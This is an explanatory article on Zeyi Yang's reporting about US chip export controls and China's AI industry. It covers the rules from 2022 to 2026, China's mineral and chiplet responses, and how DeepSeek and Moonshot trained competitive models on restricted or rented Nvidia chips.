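# Zeyi Yang's coverage of US chip export controls and China's AI development

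## Zeyi Yang's reporting and the US chip controls

Zeyi Yang covers Chinese technology for the American magazine WIRED. Much of his coverage concerns semiconductors and artificial intelligence, both of which US export controls have constrained since October 2022. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or forbids the sale. The US controls restrict China's access to the processors used to train and run AI models, and to the machines that make those processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls and has changed them many times.

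Before WIRED, Yang was the China and East Asia technology reporter at MIT Technology Review, covering semiconductors, electric vehicles, generative AI and social media. *Zeyi Yang*, a juror profile from the Shorty Awards for social media, also lists work for the technology news site Protocol, Rest of World, the South China Morning Post and Nikkei Asia. Yang's beat is China, and US policy comes up mostly when it affects Chinese companies.

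WIRED's website blocked access to its articles, so this account of Yang's work from 2025 on is based on interviews Yang gave to other outlets. The account of earlier years is based on Yang's MIT Technology Review articles. The later years are covered in less detail because the interviews include less of the reporting behind Yang's conclusions.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the calculations behind AI models. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, and running it means multiplying large grids of those numbers together. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one after another. Drawing video game graphics is a similar problem. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, introduced the GPU in 1999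 for PC games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the company's turn towards AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photo.

Training builds a model from data. The model makes a prediction, the training program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's numbers, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model. Both use compute, or processing power, but training a large model takes a great deal of it in a single run.

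One chip, or even a hundred, is too few to train the largest AI models. A US rule of January 2025 singled out models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second, the speed at which the first US controls began to apply, would need more than 10,000 years for that. Ten thousand such chips running without pause would need a little over a year. A developer who wants the model in a few months needs faster chips or several times as many.

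When the work is split among chips, they have to exchange results after each round of adjustments before any of them can start the next, so slow links leave fast chips idle. The US government's first rule set limits on both the chips and the links between them.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to finished AI chips, the tools that make chips, and the components of those tools. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts chip-design software as a fourth target, though the rules limited chip design in large part through the factories that make the chips.

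The rules controlled finished chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and connect to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition exempted powerful chips that work alone, such as those in game consoles, but not the ones that data centres wire together. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Sellers needed a licence to supply these chips to any buyer operating in China, even an American company with a data centre there. Officials told sellers to expect a refusal, so the requirement amounted to a ban.

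The 2022 controls applied to every buyer in China, military or civilian, and CSIS traces this to the failure of an earlier, narrower restriction. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. Shell companies bought the chips instead, and the National University of Defense Technology used them to build new supercomputers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, made it even harder to separate military customers from civilian ones.

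The second layer restricted the machines that print, etch and inspect chips, with thresholds that depended on the type of chip. For logic chips, which perform calculations, the threshold was roughly the 16-nanometre generation (the number is a label for the manufacturing process, and lower is more advanced). For working memory it was 18 nanometres, and for storage memory it was 128 layers of cells. A Chinese factory already past one of these thresholds lost access to a much wider range of equipment, including older machines. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had only just reached mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel. Earlier US policy had aimed to keep American technology two generations ahead. CSIS described the aim of the new rules as "strangling with an intent to kill", and read them as an attempt to push Chinese manufacturing below the level it had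 already reached.

That was strong language for a policy with a visible weakness. As CSIS also noted, Chinese firms had expected restrictions on tools and had bought far more equipment than the market seemed to need. Stockpiled machines still need spare parts and often the American supplier's engineers on site, so having them did not guarantee that firms could keep them running, and nobody knew in 2022 how long the stock would last.

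The third layer required a licence for US components meant for building chipmaking machines in China, since China might build its own if it could not buy them. CSIS judged these components the most durable American advantage because, without them, a Chinese toolmaker would have to repeat some seventy years of industrial work.

The layers make most sense together. News of the chip restrictions came out on 1 September, five weeks before the rest, and critics soon objected that forbidding Nvidia to sell would help Chinese chip designers. Nvidia then had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China by one securities firm's estimate, helped by CUDA, the software that most AI programmers write for. Chinese designers were too far behind to win the customers they needed to catch up, and the ban would send Nvidia's customers to them. CSIS thought this criticism was sound but incomplete, because the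 other layers addressed the problem. A Chinese designer might gain Nvidia's customers and still have nowhere to get an advanced chip made.

Chinese designers could have avoided the controls by having their chips made outside China, but the US government blocked this with the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule let Washington bar manufacturers in Taiwan or South Korea from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers.

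### How the rules changed

Nvidia first responded with two downgraded chips, the A800 and H800, designed to stay under the limits then in force. The controls covered only chips that crossed the thresholds for both calculating speed and link speed, so Nvidia could keep the calculating speed high by slowing the links to 400 gigabytes a second, below the threshold of 600. The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model.

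BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by measuring total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. BIS also added a measure of performance density, the same score divided by the chip's area, to stop designers from avoiding the controls by making small, dense chips for buyers to combine. Slowing the links between chips no longer exempted them. The same package extended licence requirements to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent was there. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had less calculating power but fast memory.

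BIS announced the next round of controls on 2 December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The two rules included China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip running. Some experts regard this memory as a chokepoint for China's own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rules also covered tools for advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit), extended the foreign direct product rule, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties to which sellers may not ship listed goods without a licence.

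In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could trade AI chips freely, most other countries would face caps on the compute they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused chips. The rule would also have restricted Chinese use of chips in third countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and there was no clear replacement for the next year and a half.

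In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China, which stopped sales. (The Congressional Research Service's table lists this under May, but its report cites an Nvidia filing from April.) Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

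The payment was new and legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the statute behind the export controls forbids BIS to charge for a licence. The Congressional Research Service said both provisions might be relevant but did not decide whether either applied. Former officials worried that the United States, which had until then refused to bargain over export controls in trade talks, now appeared to be doing so. The underlying dispute was about whether selling to China keeps its companies dependent on American chips or simply helps them.

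President Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, though a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which stayed off limits. On 13 January 2026, BIS put the change into a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, provided the seller met certain security and supply conditions.

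The figures do not clearly show how much this increased China's access to the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists some of the buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all large Chinese internet companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. An approval only gives permission to ship, so the committee's number is best read as an upper limit on shipments. Nvidia described its actual shipments as "limited" and said in November that they had stopped, despite the licences.

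All of these rules governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore without importing any, a practice known as remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) oddly credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The timing had much to do with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, with Alibaba as its main customer. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to Megaspeed because it was formally a Singaporean company.

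According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a seller needs a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, equivalent to 2,500 chips of the speed in the 2022 rule or about 760 of the faster H100s. Because 2,500 of the slower chips would take over four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold allows Chinese customers to run smaller jobs but not to train a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence.

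BIS adds together the compute of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting a customer's computing between them. The control also covers a change of use, so an operator cannot avoid it by buying chips for another purpose and later renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

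The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

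Many in Congress disagreed. As of 5 December 2026, the November rule appears to be BIS's latest, and Congress was now acting on the issue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified there that week about chips reaching China. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes bills that would give lawmakers more say over chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. One advocate of such laws put the chance of at least a couple passing as high as 65 percent. A likely route is the annual defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto.

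McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, expected three measures to pass by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would write the restrictions on Blackwell sales into law for at least 18 months, so no administration could trade them away in that time. The MATCH Act would ban all exports to China of immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the most sophisticated chipmaking tools China can still buy. McGuire also pointed to a gap in the existing controls, which do not stop anyone from selling AI chips to a Chinese company inside the United States.

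## Yang's reporting on how China's chip industry responded

At MIT Technology Review, Yang wrote about two Chinese responses to the US controls. In July 2023 the Chinese government restricted exports of two metals that chipmakers need, and Yang asked how much this could hurt the United States. In February 2024 he wrote about chiplets, which are small, specialised chips packaged together to work as one larger chip, and asked whether they would let China make powerful processors without the machines it could no longer buy.

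### Gallium and germanium

On 3 July 2023 China's commerce ministry and customs administration announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a government licence from the beginning of August. Lu, writing for the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia, reports that the controls cover materials including the raw metals and compounds such as gallium arsenide and gallium nitride. Phones use gallium compounds in their radio parts, and military radars use them to send stronger signals. Germanium is used in fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer whom Lu quotes, called the controls "largely symbolic" because AI processors are made of silicon.

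Yang's article, *China just fought back in the semiconductor exports war*, came out on 10 July. Yang cites experts including Felix Chang of USUHS, the US military's health sciences university. Yang expected China's export licences for metals to hurt the United States less than the US rules hurt China, because buyers could eventually get the metals elsewhere.

The argument depends on how the metals are produced. Refineries recover gallium mainly from aluminium ore and germanium mainly from zinc ore and coal ash, materials that many countries handle. The Irish Times' *Chinese ingenuity is tested as semiconductor sanctions bite* (2023) reported that China had about 90 percent of the market for gallium and 70 percent for germanium, and predicted that higher prices would bring other suppliers back. Higher prices do much less for a Chinese factory that wants an advanced lithography machine (the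 tool that prints circuit patterns onto silicon), because only ASML makes the best ones.

Other writers were more worried than Yang. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) pointed out that the restrictions cost China almost nothing. Its exports of the two metals in 2022 came to 600 million yuan, less than $100 million, so it could keep the restrictions in place for as long as it liked. This is compatible with Yang's view, since a measure can do little harm to either side. CEPA, a Washington think tank, disagreed with him more directly. It thought Western chipmakers had enough stock for the moment but should worry in the long term, because China had a near-monopoly. If substitution works, shortages should instead be worst early on and ease as new suppliers start up. The disagreement is about whether anyone outside China would build the refineries before the stocks ran out.

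China went further on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Kurtenbach (2024), in *China bans exports to U.S. of key high-tech materials*, reported that China would refuse "as a general principle" to export gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. According to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, China had never before aimed mineral controls at the United States alone or used them as a direct response to technology restrictions. This is slightly at odds with Yang's headline, which described China as already fighting back in 2023. The 2023 licences applied to buyers in every country and China justified them on national security grounds, so calling them retaliation was an inference, though CEPA made it too.

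The ban on US buyers lasted less than a year. China suspended it in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding on trade, and on 24 November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. Exports to US military users are still banned, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The general licence requirement also remains, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The current trade truce expires on 10 January, so the wider ban could return soon afterwards.

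Eleven months is too short to show whether new suppliers could replace China, so Yang's forecast for these two metals is still largely untested. But China found stronger leverage in other minerals. It put controls on seven rare-earth elements in April 2025 and broadened them that October. Law in Action, a legal blog, quotes an account that describes the October rules as China's first use of the foreign direct product rule, which the US uses to control goods made in other countries. China's 2023 controls had covered only exports from China itself. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called the October rules the "economic equivalent of nuclear war". That description is extreme, and China suspended the rules a month later, but few people had described the gallium controls in such terms.

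### How chiplets work

In *Why China is betting big on chiplets*, published in MIT Technology Review on 6 February 2024, Yang wrote that Chinese companies could still make chips for everyday uses, but the sanctions made it almost impossible for them to make more advanced ones. He presented chiplets as a workaround that could give China some self-reliance and help it keep pace with other countries. An accompanying newsletter, *This Chinese city wants to be the Silicon Valley of chiplets*, was about Wuxi, a centre of chip packaging near Shanghai.

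The Chinese government's interest in chiplets was fairly recent. Official documents barely mentioned them before 2021, but a Reuters review found at least 20 that did in the years after, according to Inquirer's *Chip wars*. The chairman of Chipuller, a Chinese chiplet company, told Reuters that China and the United States were "on the same starting line" in this technology. He had a business to promote, but the same claim would not have been plausible in most other parts of chipmaking.

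A chip's calculating speed depends mostly on how many transistors (microscopic switches) it has and how fast they switch. An advanced factory makes smaller transistors, so it fits more into the same area. An older factory that fits half as many could in principle make up for this with a chip twice as big, but a standard lithography machine can print only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, and the best AI chips are already close to that size.

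Large chips also fail more often. Defects fall on the silicon more or less at random, and one in the wrong place can ruin a chip. With D defects per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that have none is roughly e^(−A×D). Suppose a factory averages 0.2 defects per square centimetre. About 20 percent of its 8-square-centimetre chips will be free of defects, compared with 67 percent of its 2-square-centimetre chips. The factory can test the small ones, discard the bad ones and join four good ones. That gives it the same working area from less than a third of the raw silicon. (Designers of large chips reduce the penalty by adding spare circuits, so the real difference is smaller.)

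The packaging company then mounts the chiplets side by side on a base whose very fine wires connect them. The finished package can hold far more silicon than a lithography machine could print at once, and software can treat it as a single processor. Designers can also use the best available process for the chiplets that calculate and an older, cheaper one for those that handle input and output.

Packaging is the most obvious of the drawbacks. The Irish Times warned that the slightest misalignment makes the result unusable. If each chiplet has a 98 percent chance of being attached correctly, a package of four succeeds 92 percent of the time and a package of sixteen only 72 percent. A failure can waste every good chiplet already in the package. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences have built a package of sixteen, the Zhejiang Big Chip, with 16 cores on each chiplet, according to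 AleksandarK's *Chinese Researchers Want to Make Wafer-Scale RISC-V Processors*. Its designers hope to reach 1,600 cores by using an entire wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory normally cuts many chips.

Communication is harder to fix. Signals between chiplets travel further and through fewer wires than signals inside one chip, so the chiplets spend time waiting for each other. If a job takes one chiplet 100 seconds, four would ideally finish it in 25. But if exchanging results adds 5 seconds, the job takes 30, which is 3.3 times as fast as one chiplet. With sixteen chiplets and the same 5-second delay, it is only about 9 times as fast. AI calculations are unusually easy to divide up, but they also move a lot of data.

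Combining older chips to match a newer one also takes more electricity. Older transistors generally use more energy for each operation, and sending data between chiplets uses more than sending it across one chip. If an older chip does half as many operations as a newer one on the same power, two of them match its speed at twice the power, plus whatever the links between them use. The package also has to get rid of the extra heat. China is better placed than most countries to supply the extra power. DW, the German broadcaster, cites a projection by the market analysts ICIS that China will have some 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, enough to build data centres at scale even with less efficient chips.

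Pan, in *Tech war*, reports a debate among Chinese specialists over whether chiplets offer a shortcut to self-sufficiency. One expert said they might improve Chinese chips but could not replace advanced chipmaking. That seems right, partly because American companies use the same method. Nvidia's Blackwell processors join two large chips in one package, and each chip is made with a more advanced process than China has. Chiplets improve what a factory can offer at any given level of manufacturing technology, so they do little by themselves to close the gap between levels.

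The method also depends on advanced packaging tools, which BIS restricted ten months after Yang's article.

### Chinese AI chips in 2025 and 2026

Huawei, the telecoms company leading China's effort to replace Nvidia, used the approach Yang's article had described in its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, which put two processor chips in one package. In 2026 a Morgan Stanley analyst wrote that the "effective gap" with Nvidia was narrowing, partly because of this kind of design and advanced packaging, along with better networking and software. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), which cites the analyst's note, also reports that Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best. DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's current Ascend 950DT chips to run its models, but leading Chinese labs still relied largely on Nvidia for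 training.

Yang's article raised the hopes that chiplets could help China's chip industry become self-reliant and keep pace, and the hope of self-reliance has held up better. Huawei can now sell an AI chip that a major Chinese lab wants in very large numbers. It also designs the memory for the 950 series itself because US controls have cut it off from the latest products of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, though it has said little about how that memory is produced.

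Supply is the bigger problem. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, and it recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, telling customers that components were scarce. Chiplets do little to ease the shortage and may worsen it. They reduce the amount of silicon lost to defects, but a company that needs two chips to match one of Nvidia's gets half as many processors from the same number of working chips.

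Huawei has also applied the idea behind chiplets to whole data centres. Its SuperPod design will soon link as many as 100,000 Ascend chips, and the company says that fast connections can make up for the weakness of each chip. Much as with chiplets inside a package, this requires more power and adds delays between parts. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei presented an architecture for a million processors. It also brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters of a year, though an earlier launch does not by itself mean more chips. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted that the company admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up, and that some of its figures still needed a datasheet to back them.

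Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), an article on the Russian site ServerNews based on one in The Register. The comparison rests on Huawei's own data. It may well be true, but Nvidia could not sell its best chips in China, so Huawei's lead there is weak evidence of which chips customers would choose if they could buy both.

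The Chinese government has spent heavily on the industry throughout. In May 2024 it announced a third round of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. According to Fortune (2024), the new round was almost as large as the first two combined, despite notable failures and corruption scandals in earlier efforts. The controls may have strengthened the industry's resolve. At a chip trade fair in late 2025, the chairman of an industry alliance told an NPR reporter that friction with the United States was on the whole good for Chinese chipmakers (Michigan Public, 2025). Chinese chipmakers gain when their customers cannot buy from Nvidia, but China as a whole may not, because those customers have to make do with less.

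Huawei's longer-term plan is to improve its chips without the best equipment, using a technique it has announced called LogicFolding. It aims to produce chips "equivalent" to the 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031. "Equivalent" could mean that the chips perform like 1.4-nanometre ones without having transistors that small, so the target is a better guide to the performance Huawei intends than to what Chinese factories will be able to make.

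Reaching it will also take good design software. Splitting a processor into chiplets creates more design choices than engineers can work through by hand, such as where to divide the processor and how to connect the parts. American companies dominate this software, and the US government began restricting software for the most advanced chips in August 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*. Chinese software companies have backed Huawei's plan and stand to gain from it, but analysts told Cao, in *China's chip design software firms back Huawei's new scaling law*, that these companies will find it hard to break the American hold on the market.

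## The case that Chinese labs adapted to the controls

The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek surprised many American policymakers in early 2025, and Slate and KCRW both interviewed Yang, by then at WIRED, about the company. Slate's *The DeepSeek Panic*, an episode of the podcast "What Next: TBD", covered where DeepSeek came from and whether Silicon Valley and Washington were right to panic. In KCRW's *The Chinese AI startup disrupting the tech industry*, from the radio programme "Press Play", he discussed DeepSeek's chatbot and its rivalry with ChatGPT.

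DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, more than two years after the first controls. In DeepSeek-AI's own tests, published in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it performed about as well as two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which came close to the strongest American models at the time. These two models are evidence against the view that the controls kept Chinese labs far behind.

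### Buying before the rules changed

Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023 and could sell it to China until 23 October, when the US government told the company to stop immediately. Those dates come from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours stricter controls. The A800, an older chip that Nvidia had modified in the same way, was already on sale, so Chinese companies had about a year to buy one or the other.

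Gregory Allen of CSIS told a congressional committee that Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023. That figure covers everything Nvidia sold there, so spending on the two chips was lower, but Allen described the number of chips sold as enormous. Former officials told him the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, ten months before BIS acted.

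An export rule can look like a failure for a year or two simply because labs are still using chips they bought before it took effect. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on H800s, appeared 14 months after the last legal exports of those chips. Moonshot also trained Kimi K2, released in mid-2025, on H800s, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes on the model.

Chipmakers stockpiled as well. News of the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months early, and the Institute for Progress says Huawei used the time to build up about a year's supply.

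### How Nvidia designed the H800 and H20

The H800 is essentially an H100 with slower links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek employees, describes the change from the buyer's side. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between the chips in one server, runs at 400 gigabytes a second on the H800 instead of the H100's 900.

After the October 2023 rule ended H800 sales, Nvidia took the opposite approach with the H20, cutting computing speed by 85 percent but restoring the links and adding more, faster memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), a study of how to run a DeepSeek model on 16 H20s, lists the datasheet figures for all three chips.

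| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.00 | 900 |

The H20 scores 296 × 8, or 2,368, on BIS's measure of total processing performance, about half the score of a chip at the speed set in the 2022 rule. The measure doesn't include memory speed, which matters most when a model is generating text.

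A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads a large part of the model from memory and does very little arithmetic with each byte. Liu calculates that when a DeepSeek model answers 64 users at once, the chips do about 11 operations per byte. In the time it takes to read one byte, an H100 can do about 590 operations and an H20 about 74. Both chips spend most of their time waiting for memory, so the H100's extra calculating power is of little use and the chip with the faster memory produces tokens faster. The H20's memory is 19 percent faster than the H100's, close to the 20 percent advantage at inference that the Institute for Progress reports.

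The H20's advantage is limited to generating text. A model can process many tokens of a user's prompt together, which takes far more arithmetic per byte read from memory, and training is similar. For those jobs, almost seven H20s are needed to match one H100.

By early 2025 China had roughly a million H20s, according to the Institute for Progress. On these figures they were equivalent to about 150,000 H100s for training, but nearly 1.2 million for generating text, or inference. Inference had become more important than the rule's designers could have expected, because newer "reasoning" models improve their answers by writing out long chains of reasoning, and labs also generate large amounts of text to train the next model. A chip that BIS allowed because it was poor at training could therefore still help a lab build a better model.

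Chinese companies may have trained on H20s anyway. Tencent's published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mention them, though only for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training. The Institute for Progress thought Tencent had probably used them for the main training too.

Engineers also worked around the H20's weak computing power. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a system that split a model between two kinds of Nvidia chip. The part that depends on memory speed ran on H20s, and the rest ran on L40S chips, which offer cheaper computing power.

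### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek also got more out of its chips by reducing the computation each token requires, mainly with a design called mixture-of-experts.

A model's parameters are the numbers that make it up. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V3, a router scores 256 experts on how well they suit the token and sends it to the top eight. One additional expert handles every token. The layer then adds the results together, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

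The router can easily send too many tokens to the same few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek added a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers the adjustment for experts with too much work and raises it for those with too little.

According to Zhao and colleagues, training DeepSeek-V3 took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the American company Meta. DeepSeek's main training run took 54 days on 2,048 H800s. With as many operations per token as Llama and the same chip efficiency, it would have taken about a year and a half. The run used 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twenty-fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the US rule of January 2025.

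Mixture-of-experts should have been a poor fit for the H800, because the experts are spread over many chips and tokens constantly have to travel between them over the H800's slow links. DeepSeek found that communication would take about as long as calculation. Its engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that cuts the work into pieces and sends the data for one piece while the chip calculates another. They also limited each token to experts in at most four servers, because the connections between servers are slower still. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, nearly all the communication then overlapped with calculation. DeepSeek seems to have lost little computing time to the limit on link speed, though working around it took a good deal of engineering.

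DeepSeek also did most of its calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Numbers that short cannot represent very large and very small values together, so DeepSeek scaled them in small groups. In trials on two smaller models, the error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's.

Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's other main technique, saves memory when the model is running. A model chooses each new token based on all the earlier ones. It stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token: keys, which help determine how relevant that token is, and values, which carry its content. These numbers take up more memory as the conversation gets longer, and the chip has to read them again for every new token.

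DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version of the keys and values. It takes h, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, multiplies it by a matrix D to get a much shorter list, c = D × h, and saves only c, plus a small extra key that records the token's position. Two more matrices recover the keys, K × c, and the values, V × c. The model learns all these matrices during training, so it also learns which information it can discard with little effect on its output.

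DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token for this store, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This lets a company serve more users from each chip, which helps most when it cannot buy more chips.

Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, suggested at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the controls had caused this inventiveness at her own company. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that Moonshot "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency. But every lab has reason to save compute, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could apply them to many more chips. Efficiency explains how a Chinese lab reached a given level with limited hardware, but having more hardware is still an advantage.

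### The $5.6 million figure

The best-known number about DeepSeek-V3 is its training cost. The technical report counts chip time in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one chip running for an hour. The main training run took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000. The total is 2,788,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

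2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

According to the report, the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes staff costs and the cost of buying the chips, since it assumes they were rented at $2 an hour. The cost of developing R1, the DeepSeek reasoning model whose output helped train V3 in the final stage, is not included either. The figure is roughly what it would cost someone who already knew how to do it to repeat the successful run.

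Even so, it is useful evidence about the controls. Whatever DeepSeek spent on research, the final training run needed only 2,048 chips of a type that Nvidia had sold to China legally. Once the US government had allowed those sales, it would have found it very hard to keep so few chips out of the country.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 Chinese labs could also use Nvidia's best chips legally through remote access. An executive at a Singapore data centre firm called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* relays a Financial Times report that the two companies, among the largest such customers, were increasingly training their most advanced models in Southeast Asia.

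Kimi K3 drew much more attention to the practice. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot AI's launch announcement, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), says the model's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. On the programming test DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 70 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol at 73. On SWE Marathon, another programming test, it scored 42 to their 35 and 39. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker than those two models overall, but K3 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 on most of the published tests.

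Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web summarised. Several sources identified the chips as H200s. Alibaba denied that they were H200s but did not deny the arrangement. It is unclear where the chips are located. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the training also used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to a report carried by OODA Loop.

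The dispute is over how Moonshot got the Blackwells. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said Moonshot had "acquired" servers containing them and had used others in Thailand. Renting in Thailand was generally legal at the time, but buying the servers would have broken US rules. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that it had access through Southeast Asia but did not say what kind of access. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a contract for 32 servers with banned Blackwell chips inside China, based on documents that Moonshot disputes. At the usual eight chips a server, that would be 256 chips, far fewer than Alibaba's 20,000.

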